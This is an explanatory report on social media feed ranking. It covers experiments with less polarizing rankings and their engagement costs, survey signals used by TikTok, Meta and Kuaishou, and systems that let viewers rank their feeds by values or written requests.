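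Add News and the ranking that demoted toxic posts had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 SD, but the sample was too small to show that they worked better than the others. The five rankings together had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. The effects may be small partly because participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people averaged 44 minutes a day on X alone, though half spent under 20.

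The Bluesky experiment shows how an engagement-ranked feed could make opponents look worse. According to Northwestern University, the feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the higher figure may apply only to moral outrage. People with the engagement-ranked feed came to believe that partisans disliked each other more. Participants were asked how each party feels about the other, so their answers do not show that they became more hostile themselves.

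These participants also underestimated other users' tolerance of toxic posts, although the researchers had expected them to overestimate it. Brady suggests that people often see such posts surrounded by objections and conclude that everyone disapproves.

Earlier experiments run with Meta gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the newer Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, attributes the difference between those results and its own to the type of change. Showing people more from the other side may do little unless both sides can appreciate the posts.

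Attitudes improved, but people's experience on the platforms got slightly worse. Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization and the largest drop in this score, at 0.068 SD. The researchers suggest this drop occurred because news is often upsetting and the added posts came from accounts viewers had not chosen to follow. The researchers also had little chance to refine the rankings with users beforehand.

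### What a calmer feed costs the platform

A company would first want to know whether people still use its platform as much with any of these feeds. In the pooled results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The team says it does not know why X differed, but the increase shows that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise the time people spend.

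These pooled figures may not describe all five rankings, because they match the paper's separate figures for the two bridging rankings almost to the third decimal place. In a simple average across all five, time spent fell by 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and rose by only 0.13 on X. Diverse Approval went against this pattern, cutting time on X by half a minute a day with no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. The effect on time spent therefore depends on the ranking as well as the platform.

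The clearest evidence that platforms could lose engagement comes from an earlier experiment with a toxicity filter. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. It had 742 participants, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. Time spent, advertising views and other measures of engagement all fell. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold attention because they make people curious.

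*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) covers a much larger test, two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The filter in the first trial relied on reports from users, while the one in the second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them. Both filters made offensive content less visible without changing how people behaved. This result may not apply to a platform where the users are strangers arguing about politics.

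| Experiment | Change and length | Time spent | Return visits | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, one week | No significant change | 1.49 sessions a day, against 1.53 | Like rate 4.15%, against 4.96%; reshare rate 0.46%, against 0.74% |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings, several months | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X | – | No significant overall change |
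| Brady and colleagues | Engagement ranking against two alternatives, eight weeks | – | Minimum set by the study | No significant change |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden, six weeks | Down | – | Other measures of engagement down |
| *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* | Offensive content filtered, two trials | – | No change | No change |

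When Piccardi and colleagues showed people fewer hostile posts on X, the like rate was 16% lower than in the control group and the reshare rate was 38% lower. When they added hostile posts, the reshare rate was about twice that of the control group (1.07% against 0.52%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but all were in the direction one would expect if hostility drives engagement. The researchers conclude that any effect is probably small, but their results are also consistent with an effect large enough to matter to a platform.

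When viewers spend less time on a platform, the platform loses, but the viewers may be no worse off if they would rather not have spent that time there. They may, however, spend it on something similar. In their later paper on mental health, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that people with the earlier toxicity filter moved some of their time to other social media, though not to more toxic sites.

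Lower use can also make a change look more successful than it is. In a large experiment described in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), people shared fewer toxic posts, mostly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. The chance that they would share a toxic post changed less. A platform that counted only toxic shares would overestimate how much the change improved people's behaviour.

### Why a short test can mislead

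A short test measures how much people use a new feed before they have adjusted to it. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that viewers take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Someone who misses the arguments may use a calmer feed less at first and later find other reasons to open it. Another viewer may enjoy the calm for two weeks and then get bored. Of the experiments on calmer feeds described here, only the Prosocial Ranking Challenge clearly lasted long enough to detect such changes, since most people had used the new rankings for about three to four months by the final survey.

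Decisions to leave a service take even longer to show up. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two feeds. Feed A's users spend 30 minutes a day on it and 4% of them quit each month, while feed B's users spend 29 minutes and 3% quit.

| After | Feed A, total minutes a day | Feed B, total minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28,800 | 28,130 |
| 3 months | 26,542 | 26,468 |
| 4 months | 25,480 | 25,673 |
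| 12 months | 18,381 | 20,121 |

Feed A would look better in a six-week test, although feed B is ahead from the fourth month and has 9% more use after a year. The difference in how many people quit would also be hard to detect. Researchers would need more than 5,000 people on each feed to have a good chance of distinguishing 3% quitting within a month from 4%, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had about 1,400 on each of its new rankings.

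The rules of an experiment can hide the same effect. Brady and colleagues required participants to log in to Bluesky twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. This kept people in the study, but the results cannot show whether they would have used the feed less without these rules. According to the peer review file published with Brady's paper, a referee warned at the planning stage that people could log in, like the first post and leave. Piccardi and colleagues also told participants to use X every day.

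The Prosocial Ranking Challenge set no such quota. In the study's registered plan, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the team promised to compare how many people still visited each platform in the fifth month with how many had in the first. The 2026 paper reports time spent and interactions but not this comparison, which would be the most useful one for a company worried about losing its audience.

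### What browser extensions cannot show

The extensions in these studies work only on computers, but people mostly view social media on phones, where participants could still see the platform's usual feed. Stray and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low, which is plausible for polarization. Phone access also makes the cost harder to judge, because viewers who find the altered feed dull can switch to their phones. In the mental health experiment, however, participants with the filter did not report switching from computer to phone.

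The participants are also unusual. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386, all of whom reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Its extension sorted posts by their text and left photos and videos without captions in place, so the study provides little evidence about short-video apps. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the Bluesky experiment and Piccardi and colleagues' experiment all took place in the United States during the 2024 election season, so their results may not hold in calmer times or in other countries.

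An extension changes what a few thousand people read without changing what everyone else writes. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for all its users, politicians, journalists and influencers would see different posts succeed and might change their style, as might ordinary users. In the earlier toxicity-filter experiment, participants who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic, and across a whole platform this would make everyone's feed a little calmer. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to add to the benefits. But people who post for a living might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking promotes, for example by phrasing attacks in compassionate language.

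These studies also did not measure effects over years. When researchers compare a result to three years of rising polarization, they are describing its size and do not know whether it would last or grow. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. Because Bluesky accepts custom feeds, such a feed could run for years without a browser extension, though only for people who choose it.

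## How can a platform learn what viewers value without relying on clicks?

A platform can ask viewers about a video they have just watched, then train a model to predict how other viewers would answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where five of the seven platforms represented said they already used such surveys. The answers are stated preferences, but viewers have less room to flatter themselves when judging a particular video than when describing their ideal feed.

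### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform first asks randomly chosen viewers a question. Surveys interrupt viewing, so companies use them sparingly. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the time (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it learns little about videos that people skip at once.

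Next, the platform corrects for some viewers being more likely to answer surveys than others. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok does this. One model estimates the chance that each viewer will respond, largely from how many surveys they have completed before. TikTok then weights each answer by one divided by that chance, so answers from viewers who were less likely to respond count for more.

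Suppose a platform asks 1,000 keen viewers and 1,000 reluctant ones about the same video. 10% of the keen viewers answer, and 80 of those 100 liked it. 2% of the reluctant viewers answer, and 8 of those 20 liked it. Overall, 73% of the people who answered liked the video. If the platform counts each keen answer 10 times and each reluctant answer 50 times, to represent everyone it asked, the estimate falls to 60%.

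The corrected figure is right only if reluctant viewers who didn't respond would have answered like the reluctant viewers who did. TikTok's correction improved predictions for the quarter of viewers least likely to answer. The chance that the model rated a disliked video as more likely to be disliked than another video rose from 71% to 85.5%. But this test could include only viewers who had answered. Yu and colleagues also warn that some people may answer at random.

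The platform then trains a model to predict the answers from data about the viewer and the video. Behavioural data is so much more plentiful that it can outweigh the survey answers. Kuaishou therefore trains a small, separate part of its model on the answers alone, and uses that part to shift the main model slightly towards videos that people said satisfied them.

These predictions are rough. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation.

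Finally, the platform adds the predictions to the ranking score. TikTok's formula is:

final score = other scores + Σ (weight of survey answer × predicted probability of that answer)

An invented example with a weight of 0.5 shows how the added term can reverse the order of two videos:

| Video | Engagement score | Predicted chance of "satisfied" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger falls off a ladder | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
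| How to mend a puncture | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The repair video ranks above the other video once the weight passes 0.25. If the model's predictions for the two were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.52, the weight would have to pass 2.5, and the model's mistakes would then affect the rest of the feed much more.

TikTok also asks viewers whether videos are inappropriate, and ranks videos lower when it predicts that viewers would say yes. After it launched the model that makes these predictions, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate of "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%.

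### Meta's survey for Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It trains a small model to predict the answers, partly from the main ranking model's engagement predictions.

Meta compared the new model with the rule it had previously used to identify viewers' interests:

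| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all judgements that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of supposed matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than half of the videos that Meta's old rule classed as matching a viewer's interests did not match them, according to the viewers. The new model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it classes as matches.

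Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept coming back, but gives no figure. In a seven-day test at Kuaishou, "satisfied" answers and watch time also rose, each by less than 1%.

These results are better news for companies than those from the experiments with calmer feeds, some of which reduced the time people spent. Asking viewers what they like can apparently improve a feed without reducing engagement. But companies mostly publish methods they have decided to keep, so the results don't show how often using surveys reduces engagement.

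The survey also seems to have a limited role. Meta says a video with high predicted interest gets "a modest boost". Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions behind the ranking, all about behaviour, including how long a person will watch and whether they will like, skip or hide a video. The list is incomplete, so Meta may still use the survey model, but the ranking evidently still depends mostly on what people do.

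### Interests, values and what is good for a viewer

A man who is trying to give up gambling sees a video about poker. If Meta asked him how well it matches his interests, he could honestly answer "a great deal". He might also say that watching it was bad for him and that it conflicts with what he cares about, such as being someone his family can rely on. Meta would record only the first answer, and its model would recommend more poker.

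Companies often blur these differences. Meta surveys viewers about their interests, but its engineers describe the model's output as the probability that a viewer is "satisfied". Li and colleagues distinguish more carefully between questions about interests, which capture fairly lasting tastes, questions about values, and questions about satisfaction with the current video. They chose to ask about satisfaction because they wanted to know about the immediate experience, so their survey cannot measure regret the next morning.

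| Question | What a high answer indicates |
|---|---|
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | The video suits a taste the viewer already has |
| Are you satisfied with this video? | The viewer is enjoying it or finding it useful now |
| Was this video worth your time? | The viewer approves of having watched it |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | The viewer expects to come back |
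| Is this post good for the world? | The viewer approves of its effect on people in general |

None of these questions is about whether a video reflects the viewer's values. "Worth your time" comes closest to measuring whether it was good for the viewer, but Cunningham and colleagues report that it is a low standard and does little to separate fairly worthwhile videos from very worthwhile ones. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

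Small changes in a question's wording can matter. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. The question a company chooses therefore affects what its feed will favour.

Asking viewers whether a video matches their interests favours tastes they already have. Someone who has never watched anything about astronomy has little reason to say that a video about Saturn matches her interests, even if she would come to love the subject. Meta uses its survey model both to find candidate videos and to rank them, so a low prediction could exclude the Saturn video before ranking.

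That could plausibly narrow a viewer's feed, but Meta's results don't establish that it does. Meta says the model delivers more niche videos and fewer that are merely popular. Viewers may then see fewer of the videos everyone else sees, and their own feeds may cover fewer subjects. Meta didn't publish a measure of how varied each feed was, and it lists greater diversity as future work.

### Inferring values from videos

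To rank by values, a platform needs to know which values each video expresses and which ones the viewer holds. Asking about every video would take far too many surveys, so researchers are trying to infer both. *Individualized Value Discovery using LLMs for Short Video Recommendation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to simulate viewers and infer which of Schwartz's values they would perceive in a video. The researchers report that adding these values to existing recommendation models improved performance.

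This approach has so far been tested only computationally, and field experiments are still to come. Computational tests usually score a model by how well it predicts what people watched next. A better score would show that values help predict behaviour, which is useful to a platform, but not that viewers got a feed closer to their values.

Even identifying the values in a video is hard. Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Nothing*, collected 885 TikTok videos by 91 influencers popular with children and teenagers. For each of Schwartz's 19 values, trained annotators marked whether the video endorsed it, opposed it or did neither. In one video, an influencer who has never played tennis repeatedly tries and fails to return a professional's serves. The annotators marked it as endorsing achievement, because he keeps trying, and as opposing the wish to protect one's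 reputation, because he humiliates himself.

The best method used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn each video into a written script, then to find values in the script. It scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed values and false ones. It was worse at detecting opposition to a value (0.36) than endorsement of one (0.48). The highest score any method reached for a single value was 0.69, for endorsements of achievement. The scripts also left out details, such as an influencer appearing to float around the room while miming a car journey.

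Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024, but they cannot remove the disagreement that Epstein and colleagues found among ordinary readers of social media posts. The TikTok annotators agreed fairly well, partly because they had shared training and detailed guidelines, which viewers do not have.

The viewer's own values are no easier to infer. *Multi-agents based User Values Mining for Recommendation* (2025) proposes using a language model to extract them from a person's past interactions, on the grounds that values are more stable than passing interests. This approach could bring back the original problem for the man who is giving up gambling. His viewing record is full of poker, so a model given only that record might infer that he values excitement and wealth.

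Conversation may be a better source than clicks, but for now a platform would do better to ask viewers about their values directly or let them set the values themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their values, one from Schwartz's questionnaire and one from a language model that had chatted with them, without knowing which was which. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. The language model was at a disadvantage with values that had never come up in conversation.

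### Asking viewers whether they will return

Another approach is to ask viewers about their future behaviour. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries, with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. One asked about the viewer's interests, another whether the video was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts.

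The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. A model using each person's recent behaviour was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. The answers about interests (78.2%) and time well spent (78.0%) made no significant difference.

As might be expected, people who say they will return are more likely to do so. The result is useful to a platform because this one answer improved predictions so much, even when added to a detailed record of past behaviour. For people with little history, answering "very likely" was the second-strongest positive predictor of returning, behind activity on the same day and ahead of any like, share or comment.

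To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict them and adjusted a video's score only when the prediction was fairly certain. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 received a fixed boost. Those below 0.38 lost points, and lower predictions led to larger losses. Scores for videos in between stayed the same.

In a 14-day test, the number of sessions per person rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions in every 10,000, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. Complaints changed more, with reports falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues describe their measure as one of long-term value, but acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week test cannot establish lasting effects on viewers.

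The study also illustrates how companies select surveys. Its question was designed to predict whether viewers would return, and was judged by whether it did. Yu and colleagues likewise note that TikTok's satisfaction rate moves with its number of daily users, and Meta says its top-level retention measures improved every time it used its interest survey. If another question identified videos that people were glad to have seen but that left them content to close the app, it might be the best measure of value and still fail to predict return.

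Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms demote low-quality material not only to retain users but also to satisfy advertisers and regulators, or for ethical reasons. These other motives help explain why platforms survey viewers about offensive content, but they give a company less reason to keep a survey that reduces the time viewers spend on ordinary, harmless content.

### Does continued use show that a feed is valuable?

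Platforms argue that retention is itself a sign of value. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in February 2026, in a trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted and harmed a young woman. He told the court that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The Daily Journal reports that he also called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. The plaintiff's lawyer had shown jurors internal milestones for daily Instagram use, which rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 by 2026.

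The lawyer asked whether people also use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he did not think it applied. His argument is weak here because a record of people returning does not by itself show whether they came back because they found value or out of habit. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two changes to a feed raised viewing equally, although only one of them helped viewers.

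There is some evidence from platforms that people tire of some kinds of bait, and that long-run retention can detect this when clicks cannot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that removed several quality measures from some people's ranking, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages filled with ads. These people were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and grown after three months.

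But engagement-based ranking also passes the retention test. Twitter kept some people on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed. By this standard the ranked feed was much more valuable, although users were less likely to say they wanted the political posts it selected. The experiments in which people gave up Facebook also count against the argument, because on average people felt slightly better without it. They may still have valued Facebook for news or contact with friends, even if it didn't improve their mood.

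Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was more cautious at the same trial, saying that decisions that profit the company at the expense of people's wellbeing are bad for the company "over the long run". Even if he is right, the company might not notice the harm in time. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. Product teams usually decide whether to launch a change after only one or two weeks.

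A platform could separate value from habit more directly by asking the same people whether a video was worth their time and whether they would return for more like it. Bakhshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between answers to these questions, averaged by person and type of content. With a correlation of that size, many viewers could still expect to return for videos they do not consider worth watching. If a new ranking raised retention mainly among those viewers, the company would have good reason to suspect that the ranking had strengthened a habit.

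## How can viewers set the values that rank their own feed?

A man trying to give up gambling could tell a platform that he wants to see more about dependability and less about wealth, so the platform would not have to guess his values from all the poker he has watched. It would still need to identify which posts express dependability and decide how to rank a post that expresses both values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system for X that turns a viewer's choices into a ranking, and tested whether people could recognise the resulting feeds.

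### Scoring posts by value

A language model, GPT-4o, first rates how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). The researchers give the model definitions of the values and two posts they rated by hand. The model uses pictures and links as well as text.

The viewer then gives each value a weight from −1 (she wants less of it in her feed) to 1 (she wants more). The post's score is a weighted sum:

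score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

The system shows the highest-scoring posts first and keeps X's own order for ties. A viewer might, for example, weight caring at 1, achievement at 0.5 and power (which Schwartz calls "dominance") at −1, and leave the other values at 0.

| Invented post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick family | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
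| A runner finishes her first marathon | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A manager thanks his team for crushing a rival firm | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 |

The manager's post expresses as much achievement as the runner's, and a little caring, but it ranks last because this viewer dislikes displays of power. If she set the weight for power to 0, the post would score 4 and tie with the neighbours'.

Because the formula adds up the values, a post can rank high by expressing many of them weakly. If a viewer gives five values a weight of 1, a post that expresses each at 2 scores 10 and beats a post that expresses only one of them, even as strongly as possible. The formula also can't represent conditional preferences, such as wanting posts about security only when they concern politics.

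The scale also doesn't record opposition to a value. A post that mocks tradition scores 0 for tradition, just like a post about the weather. If a viewer gives tradition a weight of −1, she will see fewer posts that praise it, but the system won't specifically promote posts that attack it. For a viewer who values tradition, posts that mock it will rank lower only because other posts have moved above them.

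### How accurate the ratings are

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers used about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated for the *Whose Values?* study. On average, GPT-4o's rating was 0.95 points from the human average, while a single person's rating was 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. GPT-4o did worse than a typical person on only three of the 19 values.

*Whose Values?* compared GPT-4o with individual readers instead of their average, and found that it did slightly worse than people. A model can come close to the average reader and still misjudge what a post means to the person whose feed it ranks.

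The errors are also large enough to change the order of posts. For caring, the model was off by 1.31 points on average. In the example above, an error of that size could lower the neighbours' post from 4 to 2.69 and rank it below the marathon post.

### Whether people recognise their own feed

In March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-question survey about their values. A browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed, up to about 270 for each comparison. The researchers reranked these posts to favor one of the person's four most important values, then showed the top 20 beside the top 20 from X's own ranking, without saying which was which. Participants had to choose the feed with more content reflecting that value.

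Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, and 36.8% of them were right all four times, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 62.0% for independent action to 89.7% for caring, except for avoiding upset to others, where it was 47.1%. That is no better than guessing, though only 17 people had that comparison.

In July 2025, the researchers let 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but depending on their group, they could move one, two, three, four, five or all of them. They could watch the posts change order as they moved the sliders. Then, in four comparisons that used new posts, they tried to pick out the feed ranked by their weights.

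| Feed | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One important value, chosen from the survey | 76.1% |
| Participant moved one slider | 72.6% |
| Participant moved several sliders | 61.5% |
| All participants with sliders | 63.4% |

These percentages overstate how often people recognised their feed, because someone who cannot tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time. Assuming people guessed whenever they did not recognise their feed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment. The same estimate is 45% with one slider and 23% with several.

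Recognition fell when people moved a second slider but did not fall significantly further when they moved more. The researchers had not planned to compare one slider with several. They had planned to test for a steady decline as people moved more sliders, and they found no significant effect. The drop is plausible, since several values pull the order in different directions, but another study should confirm it.

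In a smaller test with 37 people who could move all the sliders, the researchers replaced X's order with a random one. The success rate was 69.4%, compared with 61.0% against X's order. X's ranking may already contain a little of what these people asked for, which would partly explain why the two feeds were hard to tell apart.

The experiments measured whether people recognised their feeds and, in the second one, how much effort the sliders took. Neither measure shows whether people were satisfied with the feed or better off for reading it. A viewer might see at once that a feed emphasises caring and still find it dull or preachy. Participants also earned a 50-cent bonus for getting all four comparisons right, so they were looking for signs of a value more carefully than someone casually scrolling would. Each person took part in a single session, and the researchers say only a longer study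 could show whether people would keep choosing such a feed.

### What people asked for

The weights set by the 47 people who could move every slider had an average correlation of 0.39 with the importance they gave each value in the survey, so people tended to ask for what they valued, but not always.

Interviews with 13 other people suggest why. One participant cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down, because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Another turned achievement up to get more posts about AI, and this also brought up a motivational speaker he liked, because the slider adjusts a value that is broader than the topic he wanted.

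The order of posts in the 188 feeds these 47 people made was almost unrelated to X's order. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, any two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time. The researchers conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. But a random shuffle or sufficiently poor ratings of the posts would also give a correlation near zero, so the result does not show that X's order works against people's values.

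To see which values became more prominent, the researchers added up each value's ratings across the feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. The largest possible increase in a value's total was 42.4.

| Group of values | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence, such as caring and tolerance | 4.47 |
| Openness to change, such as novelty and pleasure | 3.83 |
| Conservation, such as tradition and security | 1.31 |
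| Self-enhancement, such as achievement and power | 1.27 |

All four groups of values rose because the formula favours posts that express some value over posts that express none. Although X's feed was already rich in novelty and pleasure, people asked for more openness to change and more concern for others. More than half of the participants in the slider experiment were Democrats and only about 12% were Republicans, so a more conservative group might have raised tradition and security further.

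### A longer list of values

Schwartz's list has no entry for humour or accuracy, which many people want from a feed. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) let users of X choose from 78 values. They began with 145 values from six existing lists, three from psychology and three about social media and recommendation systems. They kept those that a reader could identify from a single post without relying too much on personal taste, then merged values that usually appeared in the same posts. The final list includes "wisdom", "true friendship", "adding humor" and "spam, reposts, bots".

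One of the values they dropped was "diversity of content", because no single post can express it. A post about Peru adds variety to a feed about football, but not to one that already has forty posts about Peru. X handles variety in a separate step for the same reason. Neither Alexandria nor the system built by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues has such a step, so viewers who care about variety cannot use their sliders to get it.

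Alexandria's browser extension scrolls through the For You feed in the background, collects about 70 posts and sends them to a language model, which rates each chosen value as absent, weak or strong in each post. Alexandria then ranks the posts with a weighted sum like the one above. The process takes five to ten seconds. In a test on 12 of the values, the model correctly judged whether a value was present 81.2% of the time.

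In interviews, ten of 12 users preferred the full list to a shorter one from a single source. However, everyone tried the shorter list first, so they had some practice before seeing the full one.

In a larger experiment, 257 people had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. The 44 with the full list set weights for about 38 values on average, almost half of the list. The most popular values included usefulness and wisdom, and people often turned down spam, collectivism and "adherence to norms". Of the 44, 31.8% used even the least popular value, "committing", which Kolluri and colleagues take as evidence that people need a long list.

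Their results also show that the weight people give a value depends on which other values are listed. People who saw "equality" in a shorter list gave it an average weight of 0.50. Those with the full list gave it only 0.07, perhaps because they could choose "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy" instead, so the lower weight doesn't show that they cared less about equality. The values people see first may also affect their choices, since the value people used most, "knowledge, informativeness", was one of five suggestions on the opening screen.

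A long list lets people be more precise, but it may make the result harder to understand. In the experiment on X, recognition fell when people moved just two sliders, so someone who has set 38 weights may have little idea which of them put a post at the top. Schwartz's shorter list shows which values conflict. Alexandria does not include those relationships, so it doesn't warn a viewer who turns up two conflicting values.

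### Describing a feed in words

Many people don't think of their feeds in terms of values. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) let Bluesky users describe what they wanted in ordinary language. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example of a request for funny posts about dogs and news of the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political.

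Bonsai builds a feed in four stages:

1. A language model turns the description into a list of possible sources and instructions, which the user can edit.
2. The system collects recent posts from those accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds.
3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the instructions. Posts the user "strongly prefers" get 8 to 10, and posts the user wants to see less often get 1 or 2. The system removes those that score 0, which means "never show".
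4. The system ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses.

The user can therefore influence which posts enter the feed, whereas the extensions for X can only reorder posts that X has already selected.

Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. All but one were academics, and Bluesky users are an unusual group, so the study shows what is possible more than what most people would do. Annotators compared posts with the instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded.

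Participants liked being able to choose subjects separately from people. One was glad to see researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics, which isn't possible by following or muting accounts. Others asked for things the system couldn't provide, such as posts by people nearby, for which it had no data. It suggested content anyway, without making clear that it couldn't do what they had asked.

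Some wishes were hard to put into words. One participant tried to describe a sense of humour, and another compared the problem to a judge's remark that he could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. One person wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down because the people living through the conflict could not tune it out. On an engagement-ranked feed, scrolling past those posts would have had a similar effect without the person having to say anything.

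### Controls that people can use now

MySky gives anyone with a Bluesky account some of this control over a feed. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team made it, and previously called it GreenEarth. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a settings panel that follows the stages of a recommendation system. Sliders set how much of the feed comes from accounts a person follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics the person has liked before, and popular posts. Raising one lowers the others. Other sliders set how much weight the ranking gives to politics, predicted engagement and "constructive" posts, and other controls lower the scores of repeated authors and topics.

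*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that MySky's score for constructive posts builds on the Challenge. The score counts moral outrage against a post, as did the Challenge ranking that raised respectful posts and lowered toxic ones, though anger and disagreement can still be constructive. Viewers can choose how much the score matters but not what it measures, which MySky's designers decide. Someone who thinks moral outrage is the right response to an injustice cannot tell the system to count it as constructive.

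The largest platforms mostly offer control over topics:

- Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which Meta launched in December 2025, lists the subjects that Instagram thinks a viewer likes in Reels. She can add subjects that she wants to see more or less of.
- On Threads, a viewer can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what she wants to see more or less of. At launch, each request affected her feed for three days.
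- TikTok has sliders for broad subjects such as sport and travel. They change how often a subject appears but don't remove it.

Topic controls would help the man who wants to avoid poker, although he may not want all his followers on Threads to know that he needs to avoid it. They are less useful to someone who wants political posts from people who are fair to their opponents, because fairness is not a topic. A written request can express that wish, but the system must be able to interpret it. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product* reports that Bluesky has also begun experimenting with Attie, an assistant that builds feeds from such requests.

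### When behaviour contradicts the request

A viewer who asks for less politics may still stop to argue with the next political post she sees. Whether her feed then shows less politics depends on how the system combines her request with her behaviour.

| System | What she can set | What her behaviour still affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders for Schwartz's values; Alexandria | The order of posts | Which posts X supplies |
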